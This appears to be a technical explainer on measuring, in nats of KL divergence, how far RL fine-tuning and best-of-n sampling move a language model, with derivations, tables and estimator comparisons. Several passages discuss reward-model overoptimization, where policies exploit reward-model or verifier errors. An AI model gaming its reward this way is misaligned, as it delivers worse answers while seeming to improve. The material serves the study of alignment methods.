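# How far reinforcement-learning fine-tuning moves a language model, and how far sampling can

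## Fine-tuning, sampling and the distance each moves a model

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for each prompt the model defines a distribution over all the answers it could give. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy.

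Developers can improve a language model's answers in two broad ways. They can change the model's weights to make good answers more probable, and reinforcement learning (RL) is now a standard way to do this. Or they can leave the weights alone, draw several answers and keep the best one. Both methods change the distribution of answers the user receives, and the distance between the new distribution and the old one can be measured.

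### The reference policy and the reward

Both methods start from the reference policy, the model before optimization, which is often a modified version of the pretrained model. To build a model that summarizes Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first trained a GPT-3-style model to imitate the posters' own summaries and used it as their reference policy. The reference policy also includes the sampling settings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a reference policy with a lowered temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.

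Both methods also need a score for each output. Stiennon and colleagues showed people pairs of summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and trained a second network, the reward model, on about 65,000 of these comparisons. The reward model outputs one number per summary, and the first summary's number minus the second's is the predicted log-odds that a person prefers the first.

A reward model's predictions of human judgment can be wrong in systematic ways. Stiennon and colleagues appended "What should I do?" to human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. Their smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time, while a larger one did so about 75% of the time. We therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score that the method optimizes, from the gold reward,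 which is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands for.

### Best-of-n, RLHF and RLVR

Best-of-n, the simpler method, draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used it on a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web. Their reference policy had learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. People preferred the highest-scoring of 64 answers to a single answer from that policy 68% of the time. They preferred an answer from an RL-trained version, optimized against the same reward model, only 58% of the time.

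Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations. Sixty-four attempts use far more computation than one and let the model visit many more websites, and the reward model can then evaluate the information from them with hindsight. The reward model was also trained mostly on imitation and best-of-n answers, so sampling may have been less likely than RL to exploit its errors. These explanations don't make best-of-n the better method in general, but they do mean it shouldn't be treated as only a baseline.

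RL fine-tuning, unlike sampling, changes the model's weights. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers. They then ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that samples answers, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

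Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as the usual kinds. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), for example, applied RL to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters, using problems from programming contests. After RL, the model was more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts. The original model did better when many attempts were allowed, because it still produced, though rarely, some correct programs that RL had made almost unattainable.

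*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and RLVR, the newest of the three.

### Divergence in nats

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the reference policy's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the new policy's. Their quotient is the density ratio of that answer. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, over answers that the new policy gives:

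$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Reported figures normally average over prompts too.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B, the better one, with probability 0.1. If optimization produces a policy that gives each answer half the time, the density ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B, with logarithm 1.61, and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A, with logarithm −0.59. Each answer comes up half the time, so the divergence is the average of the two logarithms, (1.61 − 0.59)/2, or about 0.51 nats. A policy that always answers B has a density ratio of 10 for every output, so its divergence is ln 10 = 2.30 nats. No policy can be farther from this reference, because B is the reference's less likely answer.

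One nat is a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability. If the reference model gives an answer with probability 1/e, or about 37%, a policy that always gives that answer has moved one nat. The policy has moved ten nats if the reference gives the answer only once in about 22,000 draws.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging over the reference policy's answers instead would give 0.37 nats for the half-and-half policy, and infinity for the one that always answers B, because that policy never gives A. In the direction used here, dropping an answer adds little to the divergence, while favouring answers that the reference found improbable adds a lot. As Lambert notes, this asymmetry means that the quantity is not a true distance and "KL distance" is a colloquial term.

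The size of the shift also depends on the length of the answer, because the log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. A shift averaging 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer. Unless stated otherwise, figures here are for whole answers.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

KL divergence also appears inside the training procedure. If RL maximizes the proxy reward alone, the policy may drift into answers where the reward model is simply wrong. RLHF therefore typically subtracts a penalty:

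$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, and its use in language models to Ziegler and colleagues, among others. When $\beta = 0$, the objective no longer depends on the reference policy.

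Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic in their experiments on writing style, where labelers judged only the style.

The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

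$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the tilted distribution, which reweights each answer under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward, with $Z(x)$ making the probabilities sum to one. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^{*}$ and collecting the logarithms gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ maximizes the objective.

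In the two-answer example, suppose B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0. With $\beta = 0.455$, the exponential multiplies B's weight by 9, from 0.1 to 0.9, which equals A's weight. The tilted distribution is then the earlier half-and-half policy, with a divergence of 0.51 nats from the reference. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 multiplies B's weight by 148 instead, which raises B's probability to 94% and the divergence to 1.96 nats. An answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

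The tilted distribution also earns the most expected reward of any policy with the same divergence. If another policy earned more at that divergence, it would score higher on the objective, and $\pi^{*}$ would not be the optimum. Real methods only approximate this optimum and can be measured against it. Ziegler and colleagues did this with PPO for a small model whose reward function they knew exactly, plotting what PPO achieved alongside the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so $\beta$ alone does not determine how far a model moves. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence in nats.

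### The gap as OpenAI described it in 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI published *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a short post that compared reinforcement-learning fine-tuning with sampling. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The post treated KL divergence as the amount of optimization applied to the proxy reward, and examined how performance on the true objective changes as that amount grows.

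For best-of-n, the divergence grows slowly with n. A sampler that keeps drawing until an answer falls in a chosen set has a divergence equal to the negative logarithm of that set's probability. Best-of-n does something close to this with the top 1/n of answers, so its divergence is roughly log n, and each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats. The post's formula is about one nat lower for large n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives an upper bound, not the exact value the post took it for.

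RL can move a model further than best-of-n sampling practically can. In the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarization, RL could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would have needed an n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence. OpenAI hoped that better reward models and better RL would allow much larger divergences.

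The post added that "not all nats are equal." At small divergences, best-of-n gets more out of each nat than RL does, but at large ones it needs too much computation. In the WebGPT result that the post cites, best-of-64 outperformed the RL model. Its divergence was about 3.2 nats under the formula, while the RL model's was about 12. The figure of 60,000 is the number of samples that would match RL's divergence, so it doesn't directly show how many would match the quality of RL's answers.

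The statement summarized experience with GPT-3-era models and learned reward models, before RLVR became a standard part of training. Within months, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested part of it directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They ran best-of-n with n up to 60,000 to check predictions they had made from data with n up to 1,000.

### Where a run ends and where it is best

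The 10 nats in OpenAI's statement mark a turning point in quality, but training does not stop there by itself. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure its score, the gold reward, as often as they liked while optimizing against smaller proxy reward models. Divergence rose steadily throughout RL training, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Training past that peak is called overoptimization. It looks like progress to someone watching only the training reward, which, as Lambert describes, keeps climbing while evaluations peak and decline.

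A run has two distances, one where its policy was best and one where it ended, and they can be far apart. When Stiennon and colleagues deliberately optimized policies hard against an early reward model, one policy ended 250 nats from its starting model, and the strongly optimized summaries were worse than the lightly optimized ones. The WebGPT models were stopped early, at divergences chosen partly by human evaluation. A reported divergence of tens of nats is hard to interpret without knowing which distance it is. Training longer can always increase the end distance, so the end distance is a poor guide to how much movement the improvement required.

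### Two questions

If well-aimed selection that shifts the output distribution by a few nats can match or beat a larger shift by RL, sampling might replace fine-tuning. Recent evidence gives this idea some support. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared RL-trained models with their base models token by token and found the largest differences at the start of the answer. For one of the models, Qwen3-14B, RL added little accuracy beyond what the base model reached when its answer began with a suitable cue. However, sampling needs extra compute and a scorer for every prompt, and it can only select from the answers drawn.

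The other question is whether staying close to the reference policy makes a model safe. It does not guarantee safety, even if optimization goes wrong far from that policy, so sampling's limited reach is not enough reason to prefer it. Suppose that B in the two-answer example is a harmful answer that the reward model overrates. Moving from a policy that gives B one time in ten to one that gives it every time takes only 2.3 nats, which is less than best-of-64 can supply. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that, with a faulty checker, a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The probability of exploiting the checker is sure to stay small only if both the reference policy's probability of doing so and the divergence are small. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that how much true value survives optimization depends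 on the tails of the reward model's error, meaning how often it overrates an answer by an enormous margin.

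## How far a given number of samples can move a model

How far an RL run moves a policy depends on the reward, the penalty and the length of training. With best-of-n, the distance depends almost entirely on the number of answers drawn, and a short calculation gives the divergence before sampling.

### The rank of the winning answer

For a given prompt, an answer's rank $u$ is the probability that a new answer from the reference policy scores no higher. An answer with rank 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the reference policy's answers. If no two answers tie and each is so improbable that it rarely appears twice, the ranks of reference answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

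Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest rank among n draws. That rank is below some value $t$ only if all n ranks are, which has probability $t^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, $n t^{n-1}$, against a constant density of 1 for a single draw. The density ratio of an answer at rank $u$ is therefore $n u^{n-1}$, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over winning answers:

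$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\big[\log n+(n-1)\log u\big]\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ over winners. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) reaches the same result by writing the rewards as increasing functions of exponential random variables. The result doesn't depend on the reward's scale or shape, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

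With n = 64, the density ratio is 64 at the top rank and falls to 1 at rank 0.936, so best-of-64 makes the top 6.4% of answers more likely and the rest less likely. The selected answer comes from that top group about 98.5% of the time and is almost never a mid-ranked one.

### From samples to nats and back

When n exceeds about 20, $(n-1)/n$ is close to 1, so reaching a divergence of $K$ nats takes roughly $n=e^{K+1}$ answers. Each additional nat multiplies the number of answers required by 2.72. The table assumes answers of 500 tokens.

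| Answers drawn | Divergence (nats) | Tokens generated per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2,000 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8,000 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 500,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30 million |
| 1.3 billion | 20 | 660 billion |
| 29 trillion | 30 | 15 quadrillion |

At 10,000 tokens per second, best-of-64 takes about 3 seconds per reply, and drawing 60,000 answers takes 50 minutes. Reaching 20 nats would take two years, and 30 nats about 46,000 years. The user would have to wait this long again for every reply. Faster hardware helps little, since a tenfold increase in speed adds only 2.3 nats.

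Selecting an answer piece by piece takes far fewer generated tokens to move far than selecting among whole answers. If a scorer can rate unfinished answers, a sampler could split a 500-token answer into ten blocks, draw four candidates for each block and keep the best before continuing. The divergences of the blocks add up, so the whole answer could move by as much as 6.4 nats for 2,000 generated tokens. Selecting among whole answers would take about 1,600 answers to move that far. Beirami and colleagues bound the divergence of the blockwise method and report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates. However, many scorers cannot rate unfinished answers. For example, a test suite needs a finished program.

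### When the same answer keeps coming back

The derivation assumed that every answer is rare. An answer with probability $p$ occupies an interval of ranks of width $p$, and best-of-n cannot shift probability within that interval. Let $F$ be the probability that a reference answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns $y$ with probability $F^n-(F^-)^n$. Beirami and colleagues use this to prove that the true divergence never exceeds $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The formula therefore gives the sampling reach of n, the largest divergence that best-of-n can produce with n answers.

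The true divergence can be far smaller. In one of their examples, a model gives two answers with equal probability, and one answer is better. All n draws miss the better answer with probability $2^{-n}$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log 2-h(2^{-n}),\qquad h(q)=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$$

For n = 4, the divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. For n = 64, it is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the actual divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.693 nats), its value when the policy always gives the better answer.

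Pass-or-fail scores also limit the divergence, even when every answer is rare. If 30% of the reference policy's answers pass a check, and best-of-n picks at random among those that pass, its divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, however many answers it draws. Mroueh shows that the formula is still an upper bound when several answers share the same reward, as they do here.

For long, open-ended answers, the formula is usually accurate. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer is likelier than one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. But when they tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 9B model on prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already a loose upper bound at n of about 20.

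For such cases they propose an estimator. Run best-of-n, look up the reference policy's probability $\varepsilon$ of the returned answer, and compute

$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big[\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\frac{n-1}{n}\Big]+\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big]\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

Averaging this over several runs gives the estimate. The expression is the exact divergence when the best answer has probability $\varepsilon$ and every other answer is vanishingly rare. When $n\varepsilon$ is small, it reduces to the usual formula, and when $n\varepsilon$ is large, it approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

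Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the usual formula. Based on tens of thousands of random numerical tests, they conjecture that on average it does not fall below the true divergence. The estimate can vary widely between runs if a rare, excellent answer appears in only some of them.

Users of a commercial model often cannot see $\varepsilon$, but *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can still estimate density ratios. Under best-of-n, an answer's density ratio is $\big(F^n-(F^-)^n\big)/(F-F^-)$, where $F$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than that answer and $F^-$ is the share that score strictly lower. A user can estimate both shares by drawing more answers and comparing scores.

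### What the nats buy

One measure of improvement is the win rate, how often the new policy's answer outscores a single answer from the reference policy. If we draw n + 1 answers and set one aside at random to represent the reference, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the other n wins with probability n/(n + 1). This is the win rate of best-of-n. Ties can only lower it. In the example with two equally likely answers, the win rate approaches 75% as n grows, counting a tie as half a win.

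The table also shows the average gain in reward, in standard deviations, when the reference policy's rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The last column gives the most any policy could gain at the same divergence.

| Answers drawn | Win rate | Average gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |
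| 60,000 | 99.998% | 4.27 | 4.47 |

These win rates hold only when the scorer that selects the answers also judges them. In the WebGPT experiment, the reward model would have scored the best-of-64 answer higher than a single draw about 98.5% of the time, but people preferred it only 68% of the time.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that best-of-n offers essentially the best possible trade-off between win rate and divergence when the same scorer selects the samples and judges the wins. Best-of-4, for instance, reaches an 80% win rate with a divergence of 0.636 nats, and the minimum for any policy with that win rate is about 0.617. At n = 64 the difference is around 0.0001 nats. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that best-of-n is statistically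 and computationally optimal by win rate, though it can still exploit errors in the reward model.

A sampler can match best-of-n's win rate with fewer draws on average, but it moves further from the original model. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with "rewind-and-repeat", which redraws until an answer's score passes a threshold. To match best-of-64's win rate, it would accept the top 2/65 of answers. That takes 32.5 draws on average, about half as many, but gives a KL divergence of 3.48 nats instead of 3.17. It also requires knowing where to set the threshold.

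The last column of the table comes from the tilted distribution, which has the highest expected reward for a given divergence. Multiplying a standard normal density by $\exp(r/\beta)$ raises its mean by $1/\beta$ and leaves its spread unchanged. The divergence is then $1/(2\beta^2)$, so a policy that has moved $K$ nats can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations of reward. Best-of-64 gains 2.34 of the possible 2.52, or 93%. The tilted distribution reaches the same 2.34 at about 2.7 nats.

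Mroueh proves a more general version. If the reward's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, no policy with divergence $K$ from the reference can raise the average reward by more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2K}$. This bound applies to any RL algorithm as well as to sampling. Increasing the divergence more than sixfold, from 3.2 nats to 20, raises the bound only from 2.5 standard deviations to 6.3. The bound is higher if the reference policy occasionally produces exceptionally high-scoring answers, which give the reward heavier tails.

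The gains in the table are in the reward that the method optimizes, which need not be the gold reward.

### How close best-of-n comes to the tilted distribution

Both policies multiply each answer's reference probability by a weight. For the tilted distribution the weight is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, and for best-of-n it is proportional to $u^{n-1}$. The two are equal when

$$r=b+\beta(n-1)\log u$$

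for some constant $b$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only case of exact equality when all rewards are distinct. With such a reward, good answers crowd together just below a maximum of $b$, and bad ones trail off in a long tail. Exact equality requires infinitely many possible answers, but for $d$ equally likely answers with this reward the divergence between the two policies shrinks in proportion to $1/d^2$.

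This also explains Gui and colleagues' result that best-of-n is equivalent to RLHF with a transformed reward. Replacing the reward with the logarithm of its rank doesn't change which sample best-of-n picks from any batch. Best-of-n is therefore the optimum of the penalized objective for a log-rank reward, whatever the original reward was.

Best-of-n can fall well short of the optimum for the original reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 moves 0.42 nats from the original distribution and raises the average reward from 0.09 to 0.24, while the tilted distribution reaches 0.32 at the same divergence. Best-of-4 depends only on the order of the rewards, so it raises the second answer's probability from 20% to 50% despite that answer's small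 advantage over the first. The tilted distribution leaves the second answer at 19% and gives the best answer 34%, compared with 19% under best-of-4. In this example, best-of-n gets near the optimum only when n is about 50.

Best-of-n and RL converge for very long answers, at least in simplified models of text. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) assumed that a model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. They proved that best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution if n grows as $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the divergence RL is allowed. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum over neighbouring positions.

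The theorem concerns divergence per token, so the divergence over a whole answer could still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the answer's length. The required n also soon becomes impractically large as answers get longer. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer requires about 22,000 samples and a 400-token answer about 485 million.

For finite n there is no comparable guarantee. Mroueh gives a bound for bounded rewards, but at n = 64 it is at least about 40 nats, which is too loose to be useful. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that best-of-n does not necessarily approximate the tilted distribution when n is finite. In the normal example, however, best-of-n captures over 90% of the possible gain at every n in the table, though this result depends on the shape of the reward.

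### Soft best-of-n

Plain best-of-n has only one setting, n, and it jumps from no divergence at n = 1 to as much as 0.19 nats at n = 2 and 0.43 at n = 3. Soft best-of-n adds a continuous setting. It draws n answers as before, but returns answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(r_j/\beta)}$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the highest-scoring answer always wins, which is plain best-of-n. As $\beta$ grows, the choice becomes random and the output returns to the reference policy. In between, the method produces intermediate divergences. For rewards between 0 and $R$, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the divergence from the reference policy by

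$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\exp(-R/\beta)}$$

With $n=64$ answers and $R=1$, the bound is 0.97 nats at $\beta=1$, 1.9 at $\beta=0.5$ and 3.8 at $\beta=0.2$. It is somewhat loose, because as $\beta$ approaches zero it tends to $\log n$, about one nat above the formula for plain best-of-$n$.

Because the weights depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution with the same $\beta$ as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft sampler is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\beta)/n$. With 64 answers, this bound is 0.02 nats at $\beta=0.5$, 0.57 at $\beta=0.2$, and 86 at $\beta=0.1$, which is too large to be useful. A strongly tilted distribution puts much of its probability on answers so rare that 64 draws would usually miss them, and soft best-of-n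 can only reweight the answers it has drawn.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples n from a Poisson distribution and returns the best answer. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward.

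Softening also gives some protection against a poor reward model. Aminian and colleagues generated answers with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo-2 model, selected among them with a strong and a weak reward model, and had another language model judge the results. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softening reduced the decline. Their analysis favours plain best-of-n when the reward model is accurate.

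### How many samples people use

Most published uses of best-of-n fall in the upper rows of the first table. OpenAI reported that even best-of-4, which moves the policy by at most 0.64 nats, noticeably improved human preference for WebGPT's answers. Beirami and colleagues describe n below 1,000 as the range of general interest, which puts the practical limit at about 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues made their 60,000 draws for an experiment, not to answer users.

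Schweisthal and colleagues, writing in October 2026, evaluated best-of-n sampling with n up to 256 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Best-of-256 can move a policy by at most 4.5 nats. For each of 1,319 test problems, they stored 512 answers from each of three small open models, Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B. Each pool of 512 answers can be reused for every n by counting how many of the possible subsets of size n each answer would win, so evaluating best-of-256 does not require 256 new answers for every trial.

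They also found that the largest feasible n was not always best. When an older 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected the answers, the average score it gave them kept rising with n, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. They therefore choose n by estimating accuracy from a sample of checked answers, and use a single draw if no larger n reliably improves accuracy.

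## Measuring how far a fine-tuned model has moved

A fine-tuned model's divergence from the original model is a sum over every possible answer. There are far too many answers to enumerate, and no simple formula like the one for best-of-n, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples.

### The procedure

The measurement starts with answers sampled from the tuned model for a set of prompts. Both the tuned model and the reference model assign a log-probability to every token in each answer. The measure is the tuned model's log-probability minus the reference model's, summed over the tokens in each answer and then averaged over answers and prompts. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course computes this in a few lines of code.

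Suppose an answer has three tokens. The tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the reference model gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.41, 0 and 1.39, so this answer contributes 1.79 nats and has a density ratio of 6.

The answers used to estimate the divergence must come from the tuned model, because scoring stored answers or the reference model's own answers estimates a different quantity. Averaging over prompts can also hide large differences between them. A model that has moved half a nat on nine prompts and 50 nats on a tenth has an average divergence of 5.45 nats. That is about the same as best-of-630 sampling, which shifts the output distribution by a similar amount on every prompt.

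Lambert notes that a very large divergence during training usually means a bug or a broken model. If the divergence stays very small, the run may have changed the model too little to test the training method. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes RL on looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. The divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on GSM8K, but reached only 0.003 in a run on MATH, a harder set of problems. In four more runs with a lower learning rate, it stayed near 0.0002, which was too little to tell whether the method works on hard problems.

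### Estimators and rare large ratios

The procedure above averages $\log r$, where $r$ is the density ratio of an answer drawn from the tuned model. This estimate is unbiased, but it can be negative for a single answer or a small batch, even though the true divergence is never negative.

Two common alternatives avoid negative values. One averages $\tfrac12(\log r)^2$, which is biased. The other, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, averages $\log r + 1/r - 1$. The extra terms, $1/r - 1$, are meant to reduce the variance. They cancel in expectation if the tuned model can give every answer the reference can, because the expected value of $1/r$ over the tuned model's answers is then 1.

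How well these estimators work depends on the size of the divergence. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each single-sample estimate, assuming that $\log r$ is normally distributed.

| Quantity averaged | True divergence 0.02 nats | True divergence 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| $\log r$ | 0.02 ± 0.20 | 10 ± 4.5 |
| $\tfrac12(\log r)^2$ | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 60 ± 47 |
| $\log r + 1/r - 1$ | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 10 ± 22,000 |

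At 0.02 nats, a plausible value for one token, both alternatives are much more precise than the plain log-ratio. At 10 nats, a plausible value for a whole answer, the squared version is six times too high and Schulman's version is unusable. Schulman's version fails because the tuned model almost never gives some answers that are likely under the reference model. These answers have an enormous $1/r$, and without them the average of $1/r$ would fall well below 1. A typical batch of 1,000 answers contains too few of them and gives an estimate of about 9 nats, while an occasional batch gives a far higher one. The plain log-ratio needs about 2,000 answers for a standard error of 0.1 nats.

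Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that Schulman's estimate can vary much more than the plain one. They tuned a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews towards positive ones with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without an RL loop. They drew 4,000 reviews for each of 512 prompts. With one review per prompt, the plain estimate was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and Schulman's was 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The worst cases were neutral and negative prompts, where the tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that was likely under the original model. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias in Schulman's estimate to numerical instability, but missing these rare reviews would also lower the estimate.

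They recommend a Rao–Blackwellized estimator instead. At each position, it replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, summed over the whole vocabulary. This estimate is unbiased, never negative and never more variable than the plain one. In their test, it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, so it needs about half as many answers for the same precision. The models already compute these distributions, so the estimator adds little computation, though storing them for long answers takes a lot of memory.

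A better estimate also helps when the divergence is part of the training objective. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator, and 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence were trained with the new one. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) used the new estimator to train a Norwegian model because they found the plain estimate too rough.

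### Per token or per answer

The divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, as Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Many papers report the average per token instead. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 1,000-token answer, whereas best-of-64 adds up to only about 3 nats, or 0.003 per token. The whole-answer figure is the right one for comparisons with best-of-n, because best-of-n chooses between whole answers.

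Multiplying the per-token figure by the average length can give a badly wrong estimate of the total per answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, averages its penalty over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 10 nats, and another has 1,900 tokens and a log-ratio of 19 nats. The true average is 14.5 nats per answer. The per-token rates are 0.1 and 0.01 nats, which average 0.055, and multiplying that by the mean length of 1,000 tokens gives 55 nats.

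A per-token average also hides how unevenly the change is usually spread across tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared two RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the base model on competition mathematics. The next-token distributions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. The differences were largest, on average, near the start of the answer. When the team generated text with the base model but took a small fraction of the tokens from the RL model, accuracy rose towards the RL model's level. Replacing a small fraction of the RL model's tokens with the base model's lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

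These measurements use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2. It stays finite when the sampling settings exclude a token that the other model allows, whereas the KL divergence may then be infinite. A Jensen–Shannon value can't be converted into nats of KL.

### Direction and reference

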